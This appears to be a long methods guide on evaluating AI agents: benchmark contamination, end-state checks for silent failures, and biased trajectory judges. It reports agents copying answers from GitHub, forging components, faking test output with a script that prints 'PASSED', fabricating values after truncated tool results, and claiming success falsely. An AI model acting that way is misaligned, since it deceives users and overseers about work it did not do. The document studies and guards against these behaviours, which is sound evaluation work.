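The gain may also depend on memorized data. Suppose a tool returns only part of a well-known file. The control agent stops, but the fault-trained agent has learned to continue, so it fills in the rest from memory and passes. Both agents have memorized the file equally well, but the fault-trained agent's lead would disappear on a file that neither has seen.

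### What each check can miss

| Check | What it tests for or prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks made after the training cutoff | Memorised tasks and solutions | Familiar code or templates; differences in difficulty |
| Altered versions of known tasks | Memorised solutions and rules | The alteration may make the task harder |
| Recall tests with partial prompts | Memorised tasks, solutions and rules | Memories the prompt doesn't bring out; lucky guesses |
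| Similarity to the reference solution | Memorised or copied solutions | Reworded copies; short fixes that match by chance |
| Runs with the tools removed | Answers that come from memory | Memories that help only once the agent sees the files |
| Locked network and regrading in a clean container | Answers found during the run; tampering with the grader | Memorised solutions; forgeries inside the submitted work |

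To check whether an agent has learned a fault template, developers can change only the template's surface details, such as the wording of the error or the delay before it. A sharp drop in success suggests that the agent had learned the template, but continued success gives little evidence of how it would handle held-out fault types.

### Fresh tasks and altered tasks

A task written after a model finished training can't have been in its training data. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its creators wrote from scratch and never submitted to the software projects concerned. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), 46 of the 80 coding tasks have no upstream code, although about half of these reimplement existing software, which may still be in a model's training data. Once new tasks circulate, later models may be trained on them.

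Another approach alters tasks that models may already know. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, takes 89 DeepSWE tasks and changes either what the agent must build or the code it starts from, with new tests and reference solutions to match. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats the comparison with two models in one harness.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, altered only the appearance of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered code, and rewrote the code around each bug without changing what that code did.

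| Model | Tasks | Original | Altered | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSWE / MaxxBench | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSWE / MaxxBench | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

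The MaxxBench drops are consistent with memorisation, but changing a requirement can also make a task harder for an agent that has never seen it. Kimi and DeepSeek both scored lower, but Kimi stayed ahead, and its lead fell only from 8.0 to 5.5 points.

Chen and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because the task stayed the same. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models tested that way, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2.0. In the two models whose actions they analysed, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code. On one bug, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same fix. Much of the benefit of familiarity apparently came from knowing where to look. This can distort fault tests, because an agent that knows where the code is loses little when its search tool fails.

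### What a model can recall

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the tasks. They gave each model a task's ID and a few pieces of the bug report, then revealed more pieces step by step, but withheld the code, the fix and the tests. After each step, human experts checked whether the answer contained details of the task that the prompt had not revealed. For every model, more than 65% of tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and on more than 18% the model reproduced specific parts of the fix or tests. Those parts are stronger evidence, since a model trained on a project's code might guess which file contains a bug. Repeating the test on bugs reported after the models' release would show how often experts mistake a good guess for leakage.

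Researchers can probe for hidden grading rules in a similar way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports two such probes on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, with one attempt per task. In one, the agent worked normally. In the other, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions. A judge model then looked for rules in the hidden tests that were not in anything the agent had been shown.

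| Tasks on which the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This is weak evidence of contamination by itself, because a model could get standard ranges from a harmony textbook, and a newer model may guess better than an older one. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who designed the probes, found stronger evidence by editing a task file to contradict a hidden rule. The model kept following the hidden rule, which is hard to explain as a sensible guess from the task.

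In a Terminal-Bench comparison of these two Kimi models, the arms therefore probably differ in exposure. If knowing the rule decided the result on all eight extra tasks in the first row, it would add about 13 percentage points to the newer model's score.

Models can also be exposed to test items before a study trains them. The same paper tests four open base models, the kind researchers often use as the starting point for both arms of a study. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems, including the reference solutions and even a typo. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, this model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. The adjustment probably overcorrects,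 because the model might have solved some of those items anyway.

Checking for matches can miss contaminated training data and can also suggest a leak where there was none. All four models appeared to reproduce 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but that benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model shown one sentence can write the other.

### Comparing solutions and removing tools

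*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' submissions with the reference solutions on refactoring and test-writing tasks and found no clear evidence of leakage. This comparison can catch close copies, but it would miss an agent that remembers the idea of a solution and writes it differently.

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) also compared each model's solutions with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine SWE-bench Verified problems five times each, in separate sessions, seeing only the bug report and not the code. For two problems, all five patches were byte-for-byte identical, closely matched the reference patch and passed the tests. For a third, the patches were almost identical but looked little like the reference, and none could be applied. The model seemed to remember some other fix, which a comparison with the reference alone would have missed.

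A working answer produced without tools doesn't always prove that the model memorized it. On one problem Song had suspected of contamination, all five patches fitted the unseen code, but they differed from each other and from the reference. Song concluded the suspicion was a false alarm. The score perfectly separated contaminated from genuine problems, but there were only nine problems, and Song assigned the final labels after seeing how the model behaved.

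The airline's developers could run a version of this check by removing the lookup tool and asking the agent for a passenger's current flight. If the agent repeatedly answers correctly when the request doesn't mention the flight, it must have got the answer from somewhere else.

### Answers found during the run

The simplest protection is to remove the answers from the material the agent receives. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave agents astrophysics papers whose results they had to reproduce, and masked the values that would reveal the answers. Masking can't help if the model was trained on the original paper.

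Agents with internet access can also look up answers online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the 114 failures, but a similar study cited in the paper suggests that it explains few of them. In that study, blocking leaks turned 186 passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

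Dan and colleagues therefore restricted the network so that the agent could reach only its own model, and removed the fixes from the version history. They also stopped relying on grades from the agent's own container, because a program could score full marks there by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". Their harness now copies the agent's changes into a fresh container and reruns the tests there. This exposed several agents that had forged a software component they could not download. The forged components passed the tests in the original container but failed in the clean one.

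Dan and colleagues state that the lock prevents retrieval at test time but not memorisation during training. Regrading can't detect a forgery inside the submitted changes, so they audit those changes separately. A robustness study should apply the same restrictions to every arm, because a blocked download is itself a kind of fault.

### What the 2026 audits found

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

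Dan and colleagues then reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They repaired 391 and retired 89, together 66% of the tasks. This percentage is higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes small fixes to the grading files. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work. They validated repairs to instructions by requiring a second engineer to solve the task from the new text without seeing the original task or the reference solution.

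In 141 of the 480 tasks, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. Such tasks reward contamination, because a capable agent that follows the instructions can fail while one exposed to the hidden requirement beforehand passes. Stating the requirement in the instructions removes that advantage. Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no tested system had solved in the old version, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

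The repaired benchmark has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. That leaves almost no room to show a gain when no faults are injected, although 51 harder tasks still separate weaker systems, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%. The full set could be useful for fault injection, since a failure after a fault is unlikely to mean that the task was impossible. But its fixes were public before the models' release, so an agent might recover from a fault by remembering the fix. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are newer, but given the MaxxBench drops and the hidden-rule probes, researchers can't assume they are uncontaminated either.

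*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its leakage checks, the hidden requirements its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is especially useful in a robustness study because it shows whether a gain remains after the suspect tasks are removed.

### Subtracting the effect of familiarity

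If the developers have both familiar and fresh tasks, they can estimate how much of a gain depends on familiarity. Let *F* be the success rate on familiar tasks and *N* the rate on new ones. The difference-in-differences is

(*F*(new agent) − *F*(control)) − (*N*(new agent) − *N*(control)).

With invented numbers for the airline's agents under timeouts:

| | Control | Fault-trained | Gain (points) |
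|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Matched fresh tasks | 48% | 60% | 12 |
| Difference between the gains | | | 8 |

An estimated 8 of the 20 points depend on familiarity, and the other 12 carry over to new tasks. With 500 independent runs in each of the four groups, the 95% interval for the 8 points is −0.5 to +16.5, so familiarity may have contributed nothing. The interval for the 12-point gain on new tasks is +5.9 to +18.1, so the developers can claim an improvement there even though they can't say how much familiarity added to the 20-point gain.

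The calculation assumes that training would have produced the same gain on both sets of tasks if neither had been familiar. This may not hold if the fresh tasks are harder. Suppose they are so hard that the control completes 10% of them and the trained agent 15%. The gain is then 5 points, which is 15 points less than on the original tasks, but the difference in difficulty alone may explain the gap.

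Chen and colleagues disguised 110 bugs that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, whereas its solve rate on familiar bugs fell by 11.2 points when they were disguised. They conclude that the disguise doesn't make bugs harder to solve. But the fresh bugs were already much harder, since the model solved 46.8% of the familiar ones. A proportional loss on the fresh bugs would have been only about 4 points, or four or five bugs, which a test of this size could easily miss. The number of actions the model took is better evidence that familiarity matters, because the disguise raised it by 76% on the familiar bugs and by 8% on the fresh ones.

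The airline's developers already reserve their test requests at random from one pool, which keeps the difficulty comparable as long as the reserved requests stay private. Researchers who use a public benchmark can't do this, but they can check whether the two sets are equally difficult by testing a model that predates both.

Even with perfect matching, the subtraction can't detect exposure that helps equally on both sets. If the fresh tasks use the same fault template and grader as the familiar ones, an agent that has learned to exploit that template and grader may gain 20 points on each set, and the difference will be zero.

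## Checking what the agent left behind to find silent failures

After a timeout, the airline's agent writes that the customer's flight is now on Thursday. The developers open the reservation database to see whether it is. This is an end-state check, which tests the files, records or results a run left behind and doesn't rely on what the agent said. Comparing its outcome with the agent's claim shows which failures were silent.

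### Comparing the claim with the result

| | End state correct | End state wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent claims the task is done** | Confirmed success | Silent failure |
| **Agent makes no such claim** | Unclaimed success | Honest failure |

An unclaimed success occurs when, for example, a change goes through but the agent tells the customer it couldn't confirm the change. Runs cut off at a token limit need their own row.

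Three measures come from this table:

- The silent failure rate is the number of silent failures divided by all runs.
- The silent share of failures is the number of silent failures divided by all failures.
- Claim precision is the number of confirmed successes divided by all runs in which the agent claims success.

They can move in different directions. In the airline's earlier result, success rose from 60% to 71% and silent failures rose from 4% to 5%. The 500 runs in each arm might divide as follows.

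| | Control | Fault-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed successes | 280 | 340 |
| Unclaimed successes | 20 | 15 |
| Silent failures | 20 | 25 |
| Honest failures | 180 | 120 |
| Silent failure rate | 4% | 5% |
| Silent share of failures | 10% | 17% |
| Claim precision | 93% | 93% |

The silent share rose mainly because honest failures fell by 60, which is an improvement. It would have reached 14% even if silent failures had stayed at 20. Claim precision didn't change, so a customer who hears "done" can trust it as much as before. But more customers now hear "done", and five more of them have the wrong booking. A study should publish the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

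### What an independent check needs

The checker should query the database directly, after any delayed requests have had time to finish. If it reads the reservation through the agent's lookup tool, an injected stale result can give both the checker and the agent the same wrong information.

The check also has to look for changes that nobody requested. The tests in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) check that the requested record exists, but the paper acknowledges that an agent that also creates a second record still passes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) avoids this problem in its 507 business tasks by comparing the whole final database with a correct one, field by field, which exposes duplicates and changes to unrelated records. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, marked every fiftieth production record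 as under legal hold and identified each by a hash of its original fields, so a task could add a new field without setting off a false alarm.

Some extra changes are legitimate, such as an updated timestamp, so *Task Success Is Not Enough* lists the changes each task authorises and adds a small allowance for bookkeeping.

The final state doesn't show everything the agent did. If the agent charges a fee and then refunds it, the balance ends up unchanged, and an email to the wrong person may not show up in the reservation. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate pass over the trajectory for side effects, since nobody can list in advance every way a task might go wrong.

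### Testing the checker

Checkers can have bugs, so researchers should test them on cases with known answers. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* uses several such cases. The checker must fail a run that does nothing and a run that gives the right answer without making the required changes. It must pass the reference solution and an acceptable alternative spelling of the answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier audits that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, counted empty responses as successes. Testing the checker on a run that does nothing would have caught this fault.

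The same study found a worse problem in how its own harness used τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution to get the correct final state, but it doesn't restore the agent's state afterward. The first score is unaffected, but the harness scored each run again after the session ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. An agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check. Replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database lowered success across 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points across agents, and the top-scoring agent fell to third of four.

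Checkers also reject correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 recorded failures and attributed 16 of them to the evaluator, including five answers it rejected by matching text too strictly. A second checker can find such errors, but it needs to collect its own evidence, and Gupta's did not.

### RetryRealistic: similar recovery rates, different failures

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tests agents in RetryRealistic, an environment with real files, databases and a web server on an isolated machine. The researchers wrote 30 tasks with known answers and injected nine types of fault, including timeouts, denied permissions and truncated results. Four agents attempted each task three times with each compatible fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

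A judge model compared every final answer with the known answer. It marked each run as correct, fabricated (the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value), or an honest failure. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
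| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 differ by less than five points in correct answers, but Haiku fabricates more than three times as often. Success rate alone would not show this difference in fabrication.

Truncated results caused the most fabrication, at 38.3% of runs. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table and the agent reported a total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. Denied permissions led to fabrication in 15.3% of runs and honest failure in 78.1%. To test whether the content of the tool's response caused the difference, the researchers injected the fault into the same tool at the same moment and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a partial result and 16.0% after a refusal.

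The 38.3% fabrication rate for truncation includes runs in which nothing was truncated. Across all fault types, 118 of the 2,100 faults never fired. The truncation fault fired in 307 of its 324 runs, but in 84 of those it changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. That leaves 223 runs with truncated data. If all the fabrications occurred in those runs, their fabrication rate would be 56%, so 38.3% may considerably understate how often agents fabricate when data is truncated.

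One experiment is a nearly pure case of redistributed error. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning before each action, the rate of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and honest failures fell by about the same amount. Measuring only success would have missed this shift.

The researchers also built a monitor, a stronger model that watches the agent and can send it corrections. Before the agent submits an answer, programs check whether the answer's values appear in any tool output and recompute simple totals. The agent can revise the answer once.

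| Outcome, all agents | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 33.0% |

Overall, correct answers rose and both kinds of failure fell, which is a real improvement. For Haiku, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points, so honest failures must have risen by almost 13. The monitor also gave every agent a stronger model's advice and extra chances to revise. No arm got a neutral message and the same extra turns, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from checking.

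With truncated data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activates after an error appears, and truncation doesn't produce one, so it never acted in 224 of those 324 runs. Its value check can't help much either, because a total computed from half the rows is still based on rows the agent received.

The researchers' first grading scheme sorted runs into behaviours such as retry loops, drifting off the task and fabrication. Two judge models gave the same label to 67% of a sample of 216 runs, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the same judges used the three outcomes and the known answers, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91.

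The categories can be wrong even when agreement is high. "Honest failure" here includes runs that gave no answer, and the judge doesn't mark an answer correct if it says only that the results are in a file. A run that saved the right result but didn't state it in its answer therefore counts as a failure. Inspecting the file would show whether the saved result was right.

### False success in customer service and everyday apps

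*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured how often silent failures occur when nobody injects a fault. It used 9,876 published trajectories from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It took each run's success or failure from the benchmark's result, and used text patterns to classify the agent's closing message as a claim of success ("has been processed") or an admission of failure ("I cannot").

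| Domain | Failures | Silent | Honest | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

Silent failures made up about 6% of all runs and 36% of failures. A human labeller agreed with the text-pattern labels on 91.5% of 200 failures, but that sample left out the ambiguous ones. If all the ambiguous failures were silent, the share of failures that were silent would rise to 56%. Across models, this share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length.

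In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check and change the state of the phone, which may discourage false claims or expose them in time. But telecom differs from the other domains in many ways, so we can't tell from one domain which difference matters.

The second part of the study uses AppWorld, whose agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" every time they recorded anything, so their claims are useless for this purpose. The other two, running on older models such as GPT-4o, recorded "success" in 2,014 runs, but 1,425 of those runs had failed, giving a claim precision of about 29%. All 454 runs that they recorded as "fail" had in fact failed.

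### Measuring before claiming

A change to the harness can reduce silent failures without training. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked four models to write code for mechanical parts, such as a plate with four holes. Geometry software measured each part against every requirement. In one arm, the agent got a single attempt. In another, it received the software's measurements and could claim completion only after seeing the measurements of its final version. The third arm divided the work among a planner, a coder and a checker, with the same model in all three roles. The table breaks down the 156 runs in each arm, using the study's reported totals.

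| | Single attempt | Measure, then claim | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed, correct part | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Claimed, valid part that breaks a requirement | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Claimed, no valid part | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Not claimed, correct part | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Not claimed, failed | 1 | 30 | 56 |
| Claim precision | 64% | 96% | 96% |

Rodrigues and colleagues count only the second row as silent failures, since it is easy to notice when code produces no valid part. This is sensible when engineers will open the file, but in a system that passes the claim straight to a customer, the 33 would be silent failures as well.

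The two verified arms have the same claim precision for different reasons. When the agent measured first, it produced 21 more correct parts and reported most of the remaining failures. With the separate checker, correct parts fell from 100 to 96. The checker exposed errors but didn't remove them, and it also held back 11 correct parts. An engineer may still prefer that arm to a single attempt, but its makers couldn't claim it builds parts more reliably.

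The rule about when agents can claim completion seems to matter more than the feedback. When agents got the same measurements but could claim completion for code they had not yet measured, there were 14 silent failures instead of five, and claim precision was 68%. The difference in silent failures alone is of borderline significance (*p* = 0.056), and two of the models made these runs three months after the others. Even the stricter rule can't force an agent to act on what it sees. One agent noted in its final reply that a hole was half the required length but still ended with "DONE".

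The study is also a good example of how to check the grading program itself. After a critical review, Rodrigues and colleagues added tests for properties such as the depth of holes and regraded 519 attempts. Eighteen passes became failures, 17 of them silent, and no failure became a pass. An engineer then graded 81 parts without seeing the program's verdicts and disagreed with it on 14. Ten disagreements came from one bracket whose description can reasonably be read two ways. In the other four, the engineer accepted a part that the program had rejected, and three of these had counted as silent failures. Correcting those three gives 20 silent failures for single attempts and four for measuring first. The engineer was a co-author, so an outside reviewer would make this check stronger.

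### Reporting a failure the agent can see

An agent may fail silently because it didn't notice the problem or because it noticed and reported success anyway. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) isolates the second case. In each of its 100 tasks, the model sees a request and a tool call that has plainly failed, then writes the reply to the user. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions.

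| Instructions | False success | Invented details | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Told not to make unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Must fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The form with four fields nearly eliminated false claims of success, but success was impossible in every task. A model that always reported failure would make no false claims of success, so the study can't show whether the form also makes agents deny work that they completed. The airline's developers would need to test the form on successful bookings too.

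The 22.8% also reflects the choice of tasks. Most put pressure on the model, for example by demanding a definite choice or asking it to hide the failure. In the three models tested first, false success reached 85% on forced choices but was close to zero on neutral requests. The researchers labelled all 3,600 replies by hand but don't report a second set of labels. The four fields would also have shown them which instructions the model had received.

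### Allowing for false alarms

Kraishan measured the earlier step, whether agents notice a fault at all. A judge model that wasn't told whether there had been a fault classified whether the agent's next message treated the tool's result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, but also in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

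Adjusting for that baseline lowers the detection rate from 58.8% to 44%. This assumes that agents would have flagged 26.8% of the wrong values they didn't really detect, so the share *d* that they did detect satisfies *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.268 = 0.588. Training that made an agent suspicious of everything would raise its detection rate without making it better at telling good results from bad ones, so a study needs to report false alarms for each arm.

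Kraishan excluded 226 of the 1,536 faulted trials because the fault never fired. Nearly all of these involved a missing tool or a renamed parameter. Timeouts and wrong values fired in at least 97% of their trials, so the comparison between them (91.6% against 58.8%) is the most reliable.

The study also shows that inspecting a database can miss harm. If an agent reads a wrong value and repeats it to the user, the message is wrong but the database stays correct. After a wrong value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same database state as a clean run, close to the 63.3% agreement between two clean runs, so the fault appeared almost harmless by this measure. When a customer only asks for a fare, the check has to compare the agent's answer with the true fare.

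### Correcting the rate for an imperfect check

Even a well-tested checker misses some silent failures and flags some good runs. Its sensitivity *s* is the share of silent failures that it flags, and its specificity *c* is the share of other runs that it leaves alone. If the true silent failure rate is *π*, the checker will flag a share

*p* = *sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)

of all runs. Solving for the true rate gives

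*π* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges.

Suppose the airline's checker has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 12.5% of the control agent's 1,000 runs and 8% of the fault-trained agent's.

| | Flagged | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
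| Control | 12.5% | (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 | 10% |
| Fault-trained | 8.0% | (0.080 − 0.05) / 0.75 | 4% |

The uncorrected rate falls by 4.5 points, or about a third, while the corrected rate falls by 6 points, or 60%. The uncorrected figures understate the improvement because the checker wrongly flags about 5% of good runs in both arms.

The developers also have to estimate the checker's error rates, which adds uncertainty. If they measured sensitivity on 100 known silent failures and specificity on 400 other runs, the 95% interval for the fault-trained agent's 4% would run from about 0.4% to 7.6%. More than half of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because a small error in specificity has a large effect on the estimated failure rate when failures are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by resampling its sensitivity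 (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) along with the data.

The correction becomes unreliable if the checker is weak. When *s* + *c* is close to 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the intervals can become very wide. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found only about a fifth of the problem types in a live system. If such a judge reports almost no failures, its report is weak evidence about the true rate.

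The riskiest assumption in comparing two agents is that the checker makes the same errors on both. Suppose training hasn't changed the airline agent's true silent-failure rate of 10%, but the remaining failures are harder to spot, so the checker's sensitivity falls from 80% to 35%. The checker then flags 0.35 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 8% of runs, as in the table. That 8% could mean either that silent failures fell by more than half or that they became harder to detect. The developers therefore have to measure the checker's errors separately for each arm, using both real and constructed runs. They should inspect a random sample of the runs that the checker passed, because auditing only flagged runs can't reveal the failures the checker missed.

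### Tasks with no checkable end state

A research summary leaves no database record to compare, but researchers can break it into claims and check as many as possible against something outside the agent. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) asks agents what the medical evidence shows on 65 questions taken from recent Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical trials. A judge model separately grades the direction of the effect, its size, the stated certainty and the harms, and penalizes agents for citing papers they never retrieved. A second judge from another model family agreed with the first on 94% of the decisions compared. Most of the disagreements were about one penalty, for citing an irrelevant source, and these were enough to change the ranking of agents. Studies should therefore report agreement for each criterion as well as overall.

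An answer can also be right without the agent having found it. *EVIDENT* (2026) has agents answer questions by browsing websites. Google's agent succeeded on 87.1% of English tasks, but on only 55.7% when the pages it had seen also had to support its claims. Unsupported answers may come from memory or luck, and neither is reliable when a site changes. A supported answer can still be wrong, as RetryRealistic's truncated tables show, so a study of research tasks should check both the answer and the evidence where it can. If it can check neither, it should record the outcome as unknown instead of relying on the agent's own report.

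### Keeping the test's check out of training

An agent that trains on the test's own check can learn what the check overlooks, just as it can learn a grader's hidden rules. Text-based checks are especially easy to satisfy. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* rewrote 50 honest admissions of failure as confident reports of success and left the actions unchanged. An automatic detector trained to catch false success changed its verdict on ten of the 50, even though no agent had learned to fool it.

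The studies above keep the two apart to different degrees. RetryRealistic's monitor checks answers against tool outputs, while its judge grades them against the known result. Rodrigues and colleagues show the agent the measurements of its part but never the grader's tolerances or verdicts.

The airline's developers can reserve a check just as they reserve tasks and faults. Suppose the training check reads only the flight date, and the reserved check compares the whole database. Success rises from 62% to 82% on the training check, but only from 60% to 68% on the reserved check. If every run that passes the reserved check also passes the training check, the share of runs with the right date but something else wrong has grown from 2% to 14%. The developers can claim a gain of eight points, and should look for second fees in the runs that pass only the training check. They also must not use scores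 on the reserved check to choose between versions of the agent, since that would make the check part of the training.

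## Grading trajectories without knowing which agent produced them

The airline's database shows whether the customer is on the right flight, but not why the agent failed, how much harm the failure did, or whether the agent explained the problem clearly. A human or model judge has to read the trajectory to determine those things. Knowing or guessing which agent produced it may affect the judge's grade.

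### When a study needs a judge

Some tasks have no automated test. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a copy of a hacked server's disk and asked for reports on the break-in and a plan for repairs. No program can compare such a report with a correct one, so security experts wrote 280 checkpoints and three models graded the reports against them.

Other tasks have a test that detects failure but not its cause. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents use photos and screenshots to complete tasks in simulated phone apps, and a program compared the apps' final state with the expected one. They attribute 53% of failures to agents misreading an image but otherwise working correctly. The program alone would show only that a shopping cart, for example, held the wrong quantity.

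Grading severity only partly requires a reader. The airline's developers can decide in advance that a cancelled journey home is worse than a second fee, and a program can count both, but someone has to read a misleading message to a customer to judge how serious it is.

Where an end-state check exists, its verdict should stand, and the judge should answer only the questions it leaves open.

### How unequal errors create a gain

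Suppose the control agent and the new agent each truly succeed in 500 of 1,000 runs. The judge passes every success, but also 10% of the control agent's failures and 20% of the new agent's.

| | Control | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True successes, all passed | 500 | 500 |
| Failures that the judge passes | 50 | 100 |
| Judged success rate | 55% | 60% |

The new agent appears to gain five points. The 95% interval is +0.7 to +9.3, so the result would pass a superiority test even though the agents are equally good. More runs would only narrow the interval around five points. If the judge had passed 20% of failures in both arms, both agents would have scored 60%, which is too high but would not favor either agent.

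*SSCBench* gives a real example of unequal grading error. The researchers used an automated judge to identify when agents had acted on false information in a tool's response, and compared its answers with those of human reviewers. The judge found 93% of such cases when the agent had seen contradicting evidence beforehand and 90% when the agent saw it afterwards, but only 9% when the agent never saw any.

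Suppose two airline agents each accept a false "success" in 100 runs. The first looks up the booking afterwards in 80 of those runs, and the second in 20. This judge would find about 74 of the first agent's errors and 25 of the second's, so the agent that checks less would seem far more careful.

The same judge also wrongly flagged 16 of 30 runs in which a fault occurred but did not mislead the agent, compared with 8 of 39 runs with no fault. It apparently reacted partly to the fault itself, which is unfair to an agent that handles faults well.

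### Hints about the expected verdict

A judge with tools can open the database or rerun the tests, which should make it harder to mislead. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges on about 980 trajectories from five datasets. Each judge read the trajectory, inspected the files or records the agent left, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Separate programs supplied the correct verdicts.

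In the uncued condition, the judge graded each trajectory three times and the majority verdict counted. In the cued condition, it graded the same trajectory three more times with an added note falsely stating, without evidence, that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The table uses the study's counts to show how often judges who had been right changed their verdict.

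| Judge | Correct verdicts without the note | Reversed after the note | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 | 11% |

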